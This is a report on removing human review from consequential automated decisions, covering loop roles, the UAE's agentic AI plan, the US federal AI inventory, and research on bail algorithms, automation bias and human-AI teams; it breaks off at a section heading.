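# Automated decisions with no human in the loop: what institutions risk when people stop deciding

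## What does it mean to have no human in the loop, and where is it already so?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether to pay a benefit claim, grant a loan or audit a taxpayer. Software has done some of this work for decades, but it can now handle a much wider range of decisions, and some governments and companies plan for systems that decide and act without anyone approving the individual case. This report covers *consequential decisions*, which materially change someone's rights, money, health, liberty or safety, or set a policy that does so. Refusing someone disability benefit is consequential, while filtering a spam email almost never is.

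Critics of removing the human raise four worries. If no person made a decision, there may be nobody accountable when it is wrong. People who stop deciding lose practice and may be unable to take over when the system fails. Software that looks objective can be biased by the prejudices in its data and the value choices of its designers. And a system that acts quickly and unchecked can turn a small error, or an aim nobody meant it to have, into a catastrophic loss. Supporters answer that software is faster and more consistent than officials, that it is also cheaper, which makes staffing cuts a motive, and that the human check it would replace often does little good.

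### Who can stop an error, and when

People who build and regulate automated decision systems describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides, acts and takes in the result. The different roles a person can have in this loop are easiest to compare in a single case. Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for housing benefit. Her last payslip includes redundancy pay, but the software counts the total as an ordinary month's wages. That puts her income over the limit, so the software produces a refusal.

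With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The recommended refusal waits in a caseworker's queue, and he can catch the mistake only if he opens the payslip and notices the redundancy pay. If he does, he rejects the recommendation, which is called an *override*. Correcting the mistake takes a few minutes, and the claimant never learns that anything went wrong.

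With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The refusal letter goes out, and a supervisor sees it as one line among several hundred that day. He can recall the letter or suspend the system, but only if something on the screen prompts him to. A sudden jump in refusals might do that, but one wrong refusal, with the payslip filed elsewhere, probably won't.

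A *human over the loop* is further from individual decisions, setting the system's goals and limits and reviewing its results in aggregate. Managers at the benefits department chose the income ceiling, and perhaps ruled that the software may refuse a claim but may not demand repayment of an old one. They review the figures every quarter. If the software has wrongly refused a thousand claimants because of their redundancy pay, the refusal rate among the recently unemployed will look odd, and the department can fix the fault and reopen the cases. By then the woman may have lost her flat, and if hers is the only such case, managers will never see the error in the figures.

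Finally, people may be *out of the loop*, meaning that nobody approves, watches or reviews the decisions. Only the claimant can then start a correction, by appealing or going to court, and to do that she has to know that software decided her claim and work out what it got wrong.

"No human in the loop" means that nobody approves the individual case, which is true of every one of these arrangements except the caseworker with his queue. The phrase applies equally to a department with alert supervisors and regular audits and to one that switched its system on and forgot about it. Much of the argument about automation goes wrong because one side is picturing the first department and the other side the second. Even specialists use the terms loosely. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, recommends "human-in-the-loop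 by design", by which he means sorting decisions into those a government can automate fully, those that require human review and those that people must lead. Under that scheme, some decisions would have no human in the loop.

Sorting decisions this way is sensible, and a department can sort by outcome as well as by subject. It might let software grant claims on its own but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, because a family wrongly refused can lose its home, whereas a wrong payment costs the state some money.

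### Rules, scores and agents

What a supervisor can usefully do also depends on the kind of software.

The oldest kind of system applies *fixed rules*. Programmers write out each condition, such as refusing anyone whose monthly income exceeds the ceiling, and people oversee the system by reading those rules. If a line of code wrongly adds up every payment on a payslip, anyone with access to the code can find that line, predict who else it will affect and correct it for all of them. The error recurs for everyone in the same position, which spreads the damage but also makes the cause possible to find.

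Other systems *learn a score from data*. Developers supply thousands of past cases with their outcomes, and a training procedure finds the numerical weights that best predict those outcomes. The model then gives each new claim a score, such as a 0.83 probability of fraud, and someone at the department chooses the cut-off above which claims go to investigators. The code contains no rule about redundancy pay. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that administrators can trace an odd result from a traditional database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce. Oversight therefore has to be largely statistical. Reviewers compare scores with actual outcomes across many cases and separately for different groups, and they repeat the comparison as the population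 changes. Anyone can dispute the department's choice of cut-off without understanding the model.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools and accounts, without instruction at each step. Given the housing claim, an agent might read the payslip, query the tax authority's records, email the former employer, reach a decision, stop a payment and send the letter. Checking the final answer is too late, because earlier steps, such as emailing the employer, have already had effects. The agent may also take different steps the next time, so testing covers only a sample of what it could do.

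For this reason, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Organisations traditionally control who may read which data. They argue that an agent also needs limits on what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take, and that these limits must be enforced at the moment it acts. In the housing case, the department might let the agent read tax records but not change them, and suspend a payment for ten days but not cancel it, and these limits would apply whether or not a supervisor was watching.

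Real systems often combine fixed rules, learned models and agents. For example, an agent can retrieve a fraud score from a learned model and then apply a fixed income ceiling. Anyone tracing an error must then check the model, the rule and how the agent combined them.

### Where it is already ordinary

In private business, decisions with no human in the loop are common and mostly go unremarked. A bank's software approves or declines a card payment while the customer stands at the till. Online lenders can decide on an application, and insurance websites can price motor cover, within seconds, before any employee could have read the details. These systems use rules and scores learned from data. Risk managers are typically over the loop, setting the cut-offs and monitoring the loss rates.

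Companies' AI agents are newer, and it is harder to tell what they are allowed to do. In May 2026, the chief executive of ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state-owned oil company, told a government retreat that it had more than 115 AI agents in its corporate services, including human resources, finance, procurement and auditing. Employees had built another 3,000 models for their own daily tasks, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. These figures don't show whether an agent in human resources can reject a job applicant or only sorts the applications for someone who can.

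### The United Arab Emirates plan

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious government programme. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, quotes him on "autonomous execution and decision-making" and on models that run a series of actions "without human intervention". The government would assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change, how quickly they implement the new standards, and how well they understand the technology. It also promised to phase the rollout and keep assessing performance and impact. But ministers who are assessed partly on speed have more reason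 to launch an agent they have doubts about than to delay it.

The government's 50% target covers a large amount of work. Federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 digital services in 2025, tbreak reported. The target is also open to interpretation. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists or enables, particularly simple, high-volume ones. He thinks problems of trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The government could therefore meet its target with officials still approving every consequential decision, or with officials approving very few.

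The government's use of agents is modest so far. On 20 May 2026 it launched four, for procurement, tax auditing, "customer happiness" and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) defines agents as AI that makes decisions and achieves goals "with limited supervision", but the jobs it lists are mostly assistance. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the tax agent improves data checking and the review process, and the customer agent finds information for staff who deal with the public. The technical agent, which manages IT services, comes closest to acting alone, but its work falls some way short of consequential decisions. None of the four is described as setting a tax bill or awarding a contract by itself.

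The finance ministry also uses generative AI, which produces text or speech on request, in its call centre. According to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance integrates generative AI into call centre*, the centre resolved 97.11% of queries at first contact in the first half of 2026, against a target of 90%. This figure is about answering questions and has little bearing on whether an AI could safely decide what a taxpayer owes.

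Most of the rest is preparation. In May, the cabinet approved a first list of services for conversion, training for 80,000 employees, and project teams headed by ministers, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A 90-day sprint followed, in which each of 50 federal entities had to complete "a full agentic AI service launch". Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes the last of the sprint's three phases as implementation planning, so an entity could apparently finish with a plan and no working agent. A ministerial council did not clear the whole project to enter its implementation phase until September, according to Middle East AI News.

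In late November the cabinet approved a full strategy and launched FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run their agents. Two days later the government named 17 partners for it. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that the strategy's targets include cutting the time government operations take by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%. From March 2027, the public is due to reach government services through an assistant called Mira. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, adds that an "Agent Control Tower" will oversee the agents, and that AI systems and human reviewers will continuously audit the tower. If that is accurate, the government intends to keep people on or over the loop, helped by other AI systems.

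A separate track of the programme brings AI into policy formulation and strategic planning under the principle "human leads, AI enables", Middle East AI News reports. In September the cabinet adopted its own AI adviser. Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making* presents it as support for decisions that ministers still make. The principle is in tension with April's talk of autonomous decision-making, and eight months into the two-year timeline, the systems in use look closer to the principle than to autonomy.

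### The United States inventory

The United States has no comparable target, but it publishes far more detail. Federal agencies must report their AI uses each year to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2025 reports list 3,611 uses, including 447 from the Department of Health and Human Services, the most of any agency, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

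The list excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies also need not itemise many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products unless they are high-impact. The growth rate is uncertain too. Brookings puts the rise from 2024 at 69%, while GovExec, which uses a lower count for 2024, puts it at 105%. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had changed its reporting and had not greatly changed its use of AI.

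A listed use may not be running, either. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, rebuilt from OMB's data file, has the following breakdown.

| Stage | Uses |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage given | 338 |

Fewer than three in ten are in full operation, and many of those play no part in deciding anyone's case, since science and administration are the largest categories.

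Reported systems that make consequential decisions alone should be among the 445 uses that agencies label "high-impact". The label comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to agency heads. It applies when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted by National Law Review. This is close to the definition of a consequential decision above, but it depends on how much the output matters to the decision, so a use can qualify whether or not an official signs off each case. The Department of Veterans Affairs' 215 high-impact uses include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. So 445 is better read as a rough ceiling on the number of reported systems that make consequential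 decisions alone than as an estimate of it.

That figure may be too low even as a ceiling, because agencies apply the high-impact label themselves. They decided that a further 110 uses that looked high-impact were not, often reasoning that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, thinks it may give a loophole to officials who don't want their system covered. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to determine. Her objection seems right for any system that advises an official, but it is weaker where no official is involved, because the AI's output is then plainly the basis for whatever happens.

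High-impact uses require safeguards, including human oversight and a remedy or appeal for the people affected. By AI Analytics' count, agencies report an established human failsafe for 37 of the 445 high-impact uses and an established appeal process for 16. Some others are in progress, and agencies left both fields blank for about 71%. A blank does not necessarily mean the safeguard is missing, and some of these systems are not yet in use. But among the high-impact systems already deployed, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information on how the agency manages the risks. So for most of them, someone like the woman with the redundancy pay could not learn from the inventory who could have caught the mistake.

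## Why do institutions want to take people out of decisions?

Institutions usually give some mix of four reasons for wanting to take the caseworker out of cases like the housing claim: people cost too much given the number of cases, work slowly, disagree with one another, and are often wrong. Each reason needs its own evidence, and an agency with a good argument on cost may have a poor one on accuracy.

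### Volume and cost

Human approval takes staff time for every case, so the total grows with the caseload. If officials spent one minute on each of the UAE's 308 million yearly transactions, the work would take about 5.1 million hours, or nearly 3,000 people working full time for a year. Most of those transactions are trivial, but a government handling that many has to ration its staff's attention.

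Staffing cuts leave even fewer people to oversee decisions. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back. He said agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role" and should run without a person only where the agency has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and has a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. Staff would also monitor the networks and tools continuously.

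These are sensible conditions for a security lead to set, and they would limit the damage an agent could do to the department's computers. They would not reveal whether an agent had wrongly refused a farmer a loan. Ajay Phogat, an official from US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. He compared handing power to AI with giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible for what happens.

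Cutting costs is the weakest of the four reasons, because on its own it would justify replacing a good official with a bad but cheaper program. *The Automated Administrative State* describes how under-resourced American benefits agencies automated largely to contain costs. It reports that programmers, mostly through mistakes or inattention, built wrong rules into the systems, which then cut off people's benefits without explanation.

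Automation can also save less than it seems to. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). A member of Congress replied that some employees were getting incorrect information from the department's claims technology. In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported employees' complaints that a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. People still process these claims, so the department's experience is poor evidence about full automation, but it suggests that a tool meant to save time can create work elsewhere.

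### Speed

Some decisions, such as approving a card payment, must be made faster than a person can make them. A driverless car has even less time to brake. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues for human decisions in courts and hospitals, but treats autonomous vehicles and weapons separately because people often cannot retake control of them quickly enough.

A benefits office rarely faces that kind of deadline, so the argument for automating its decisions is that delay harms people. Someone who is entitled to unemployment benefit but waits four months for a ruling spends those months in the same position as someone who was refused, even if the office later counts the ruling as correct.

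AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) recounts Nevada's plan to use generative AI to cut unemployment-benefit rulings "from three hours to five minutes". The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or changing the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign or revise it. But if the five minutes include this review, the referee could not read much of the transcript. Most of the time saved would then come from reducing the referee's work, even though a person would still sign every ruling.

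### Consistency

Officials often decide similar cases differently, and researchers call this unwanted scatter *noise*. It differs from bias, which pushes decisions in one direction. If one caseworker refuses every borderline claim and her colleague grants them all, the office's average may look reasonable even though each claimant's result depends on who handles the claim.

Asylum cases give a clean measure of noise because courts assign them to judges at random, so over many cases each judge should see a similar mix. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites studies that still found extreme variation between judges. In one, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues (2007) found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of winning asylum before one judge and a 5% chance before another in the same building.

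Supporters of automation argue that it makes decisions more consistent. Software that applies fixed rules or a learned score does give the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, but an AI agent may not, so the argument is weaker for the newest systems. Supporters also say that an agency can correct one program more easily than it can retrain thousands of officials. But until somebody notices a fault in the program, it affects many more cases than one careless caseworker's mistakes would.

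### Accuracy: the New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence that software can outperform officials. The study covers bail decisions in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision rests on a fairly narrow prediction of what the defendant will do if released, above all whether he will return to court.

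The researchers had records of about 758,000 defendants whom police arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on facts from these records, such as age, current charge and criminal history. The model combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, and predicted each defendant's risk.

Checking the model against the judges was harder, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers could not assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. The judge may have jailed him because of something she saw in the courtroom that was not in the database, such as a gang tattoo.

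The researchers got around this problem by using the fact that cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, which are similar on average, and the lenient judge releases 900 defendants while the strict one releases 800. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 900 and "jail" on paper the 100 whom the model rates as riskiest. They then compare the remaining 800 with the strict judge's 800. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so their later behaviour is on record. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to guess, and they tested a range of assumptions.

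In one simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, though violent crime also fell in the simulations. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

The study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges did. Presumably it reproduced their habits without their day-to-day inconsistency, so some of their error was random.

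Later research has narrowed the claim. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) write in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that predicting who will miss court is "enormously difficult for all people". In a separate paper, Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the Kleinberg data while assuming less about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. He also simulated replacing judges and found, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that automating the decisions where they made systematic mistakes was a clear improvement, while automating every decision was better or worse depending on how one weighs jailing people against the misconduct it prevents.

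No court ran the Kleinberg model either. The tools that courts do use are mostly older and simpler, and they are only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who goes on to miss court or reoffend and another who doesn't, six common pretrial tools would rank the pair correctly between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that one of these tools, the Public Safety Assessment, did worse than judges working unaided. It raised more false alarms, so following it would have meant demanding cash bail from more people who posed no problem. When Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated the use of Virginia's sentencing tool, fewer people were behind bars but reoffending rose slightly. An agency therefore can't rely on the 2018 figures to justify the product it is about to buy.

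### The legal scholars' case

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for years that the law should judge automated systems against real officials. In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), Coglianese and Lai write that officials tire, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and suppress dissent in groups. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), they ask "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones" and cite an estimate that machine learning could help water-pollution inspectors identify up to 600% more violators.

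They argue that an agency should automate decisions only if it has the money and expertise to run the system, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, and plenty of relevant data that still fit the people whose cases the system will handle. The system should also improve on what the agency has now.

European law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and American law has moved tentatively in the same direction. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) of the University of Chicago asks what could justify such a right. He considers accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society, and concludes that none of them supports a general right. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective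 machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement. The city then found far fewer of the defective pipes. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that respects due process, privacy and equality.

He also doubts that a human decision is always the more dignified one. A claimant can find it humiliating to face a hurried official who ranks her in minutes and may simply dislike her. Coglianese takes up this point in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), adding that some people wait years for human agencies to decide their cases. He also notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute service are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. But the stakes in online shopping are low and customers can go elsewhere, while a benefit claimant can't apply to another government.

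Critics reply that better results aren't enough to justify taking people out of decisions. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations, which arguments for automation based on human error leave out. Susienka goes further, arguing that someone facing life in prison, or losing cover for a treatment that would save her life, is owed a decision from a person who grasps what is at stake, even if software would reach the same answer. No gain in accuracy can answer that objection. It is persuasive for a judge or a doctor, but less so where a claimant currently gets a form letter from an official she will never meet. Coglianese (2021) partly agrees, warning that an automated state could be less empathic, but cautions against overstating how much empathy bureaucracies show now.

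In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that the European right to a human decision has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity. He wants the law to involve people before, after and above the loop, with better ways to shape and contest automated decisions.

### Where the argument holds

The accuracy argument applies only when someone can measure the goal. This is possible with Flint's pipes, because a crew can dig one up and look at it. Bail comes fairly close, since the judge's question is narrow and the court records who turns up. Sentencing is a poor fit, because a judge must also weigh punishment and deterrence, and no later event reveals what the right sentence was. Huq himself would keep machines out of decisions that need moral judgement and those where there is nothing suitable to predict. Even a measurable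 goal can be biased, as when arrests are used to measure crime.

The consistency argument is strongest for asylum decisions, which have some of the worst noise ever measured. But governments seldom learn what happened to the people they sent back, so software could make Miami's judges agree with one another without anyone finding out whether their decisions were right.

The setting also has to stay reasonably stable. In January 2020 New York changed its bail law so that most people charged with nonviolent offences go free before trial, whatever their predicted risk. As Yale Scientific pointed out, this made risk scores largely irrelevant in those cases, and the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated were for a system that no longer exists. Companies also have to deal with change. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) argues that once a decision is computable, owners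 gain less from leaving it to a manager, but that no corporation has done away with managers' discretion because some changes are impossible to foresee. A purchasing program might buy at the lowest price and miss rumours that the supplier is in trouble. People also forecast badly in a crisis, so the setting doesn't have to be perfectly stable. Payment fraud shifts constantly, but banks learn about their mistakes quickly enough to retrain their models. An agency that discovers its errors only after years of appeals cannot correct its model in time.

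A fair comparison with officials is the hardest condition to meet. In a well-known experiment, lay people predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got the same result, but only under the original conditions, in which participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without that feedback, which judges don't get either, the algorithm was clearly more accurate. It was also more accurate when both it and the participants had fuller information about each defendant. These results favour the algorithm, but the participants were not judges, and they read tidy summaries instead of meeting anyone. A proper test would compare the software with working officials on the same cases, and count delays and the cost of corrections for both.

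A comparison between software and officials would also have to settle which officials to use. Coglianese and Lai compare automation with the status quo, which is the practical choice for an administrator with a fixed budget. But the status quo at many agencies includes recent staff cuts, and software that outperforms an exhausted, half-staffed office might do worse than the same office fully staffed. A government that made those cuts should compare the software with both the current office and a fully staffed one before it concludes that human decision-making was the problem.

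## Does a human reviewer make automated decisions better?

Many laws and policies keep a human in the loop as a compromise between having officials decide and having software decide. Removing that person makes decisions less accurate only to the extent that their checks were improving them.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can change an outcome in two ways. She can correct an output that was wrong, or she can overturn one that was right. Review reduces the total number of errors only if she does the first more often than the second:

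*share of outputs that are wrong × share of those she catches > share of outputs that are right × share of those she wrongly overturns*

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 100,000 claims a year, and its human reviewers catch 60% of the software's mistakes but wrongly overturn 3% of its correct decisions. Whether the reviewers reduce the total number of mistakes depends on how often the software is wrong.

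| Software's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,000 | 1,500 | 28,500 fewer errors |
| 10% | 6,000 | 2,700 | 3,300 fewer errors |
| 5% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 150 fewer errors |
| 2% | 1,200 | 2,940 | 1,740 more errors |

The break-even point is an error rate of about 4.8%. Below that, these reviewers introduce more errors than they fix, because there are so many correct decisions they could wrongly overturn. More accurate software therefore needs more careful reviewers. If the software errs in 1% of cases and the reviewers still catch 60% of the mistakes, they must overturn no more than about one correct decision in 165 to avoid making the results worse.

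This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose the office sends its reviewers only the proposed refusals and counts a wrong refusal as five times as bad as a wrong payment. The break-even point then falls to about 1%, so the same reviewers are worth having even if the software is fairly accurate.

An agency would need all of these figures to know whether its reviewers help, but the people who write the rules seldom ask for them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world and finds that they rarely cite evidence that human oversight works. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as European data protection law does. An agency can avoid that restriction by having an official sign every decision. Another 14 stress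 that officials keep their discretion, which helps only if they use it well. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it.

Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore create a "false sense of security" that makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software. He wants agencies to justify each system in public before using it. Several larger studies published since his survey have found more mixed results.

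### Accepting too much and overruling too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In the housing claim from the first section, a caseworker who never opens the payslip because the software raised no alert makes an omission error. If he opens it, sees the redundancy pay and signs the refusal anyway, he makes a commission error. In both cases, human review catches fewer of the software's mistakes.

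*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggested rating was wrong.

A reviewer may also have good personal reasons to agree with the machine, since she may have to explain herself if she rejects a recommendation that later proves correct. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed official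 advice is easier to defend if the defendant commits a crime.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and how often defendants missed court or reoffended changed little.

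People can also trust software too little. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, and it leads reviewers to overturn a larger share of correct outputs. An experiment at the European Commission's research centre found signs of both too much and too little trust in the same people.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 528 volunteers in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. They used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans mildly. The "fair" kind ignored both. The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose between pairs of these volunteers as workers or borrowers, and paid them according to how well one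 of the people they chose had performed. Some participants had no AI advice, some had the fair adviser and some had the generic one. The researchers told them which adviser they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI adviser, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without any AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair adviser removed the gender bias but not the preference for Germans. The generic adviser reversed the gender bias, so that participants favoured men.

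Yet participants ignored much of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The researchers therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, although the advice still influenced participants enough to reverse a bias.

The stakes in the experiment were only a few euros, and the researchers did not test the advisers' accuracy on a separate set of people, so the advice may have been less accurate than it looked. Still, the participants were professionals in the relevant fields, and telling them about the risk of discrimination did not lead them to prevent it. In follow-up interviews, they asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

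### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Bail decisions give better evidence because they are real. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied an American city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant but did not have to follow the recommendation. Between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

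A judge may override the algorithm because they accept more risk than its designers did, which is not necessarily a mistake. To allow for this, the researchers estimated how many defendants would have missed court or reoffended if each judge had released the same share of people but chosen them by the algorithm's ranking. They then compared that estimate with the number who did so among the defendants the judge actually released.

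On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The two groups were alike in demographics, politics and years of experience, though the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, a weaker judge became less likely to release unrelated defendants, by about 12 percentage points at the peak. The better judges showed no such reaction. In a survey, the better judges said they considered relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, such as drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight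 on demographic factors, including race.

The study is strong evidence against letting every judge override this algorithm. It doesn't support banning all overrides, because a ban would also lose the contribution of the best tenth of judges. The court could instead let judges override only where their record justified it, but it might need years of outcomes to distinguish skill from luck. The study also covers only one city and one tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider research on courts and found only limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

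### Comparing the team with each of its members

Hundreds of experiments have measured how people perform with and without AI, but which comparison matters depends on the decision an agency faces. An agency deciding whether to buy the software should compare a person using it with a person working alone. An agency that already has the software and is deciding whether to remove the reviewer should compare the two together with the software alone. It can be right both to buy the software and to remove the reviewer, because the software may improve a person's decisions and still perform better without the person.

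*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which is what most official decisions require.

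The most useful result for an agency is that combining a person with an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (*g* = −0.54), but beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. For every 100 reviews, people introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

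This is a problem for policies that rely on review. An official's review is most likely to make the results worse when software outperforms officials, which is also when agencies have the best reason to automate a decision.

The average loss is less certain than that pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23. But in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the human checks on their work were small. Most researchers never tested the AI by itself, so only 171 of the 1,955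 results bear on the second comparison, and most of the experiments don't help in deciding whether to remove a reviewer.

### Reviewers who do help

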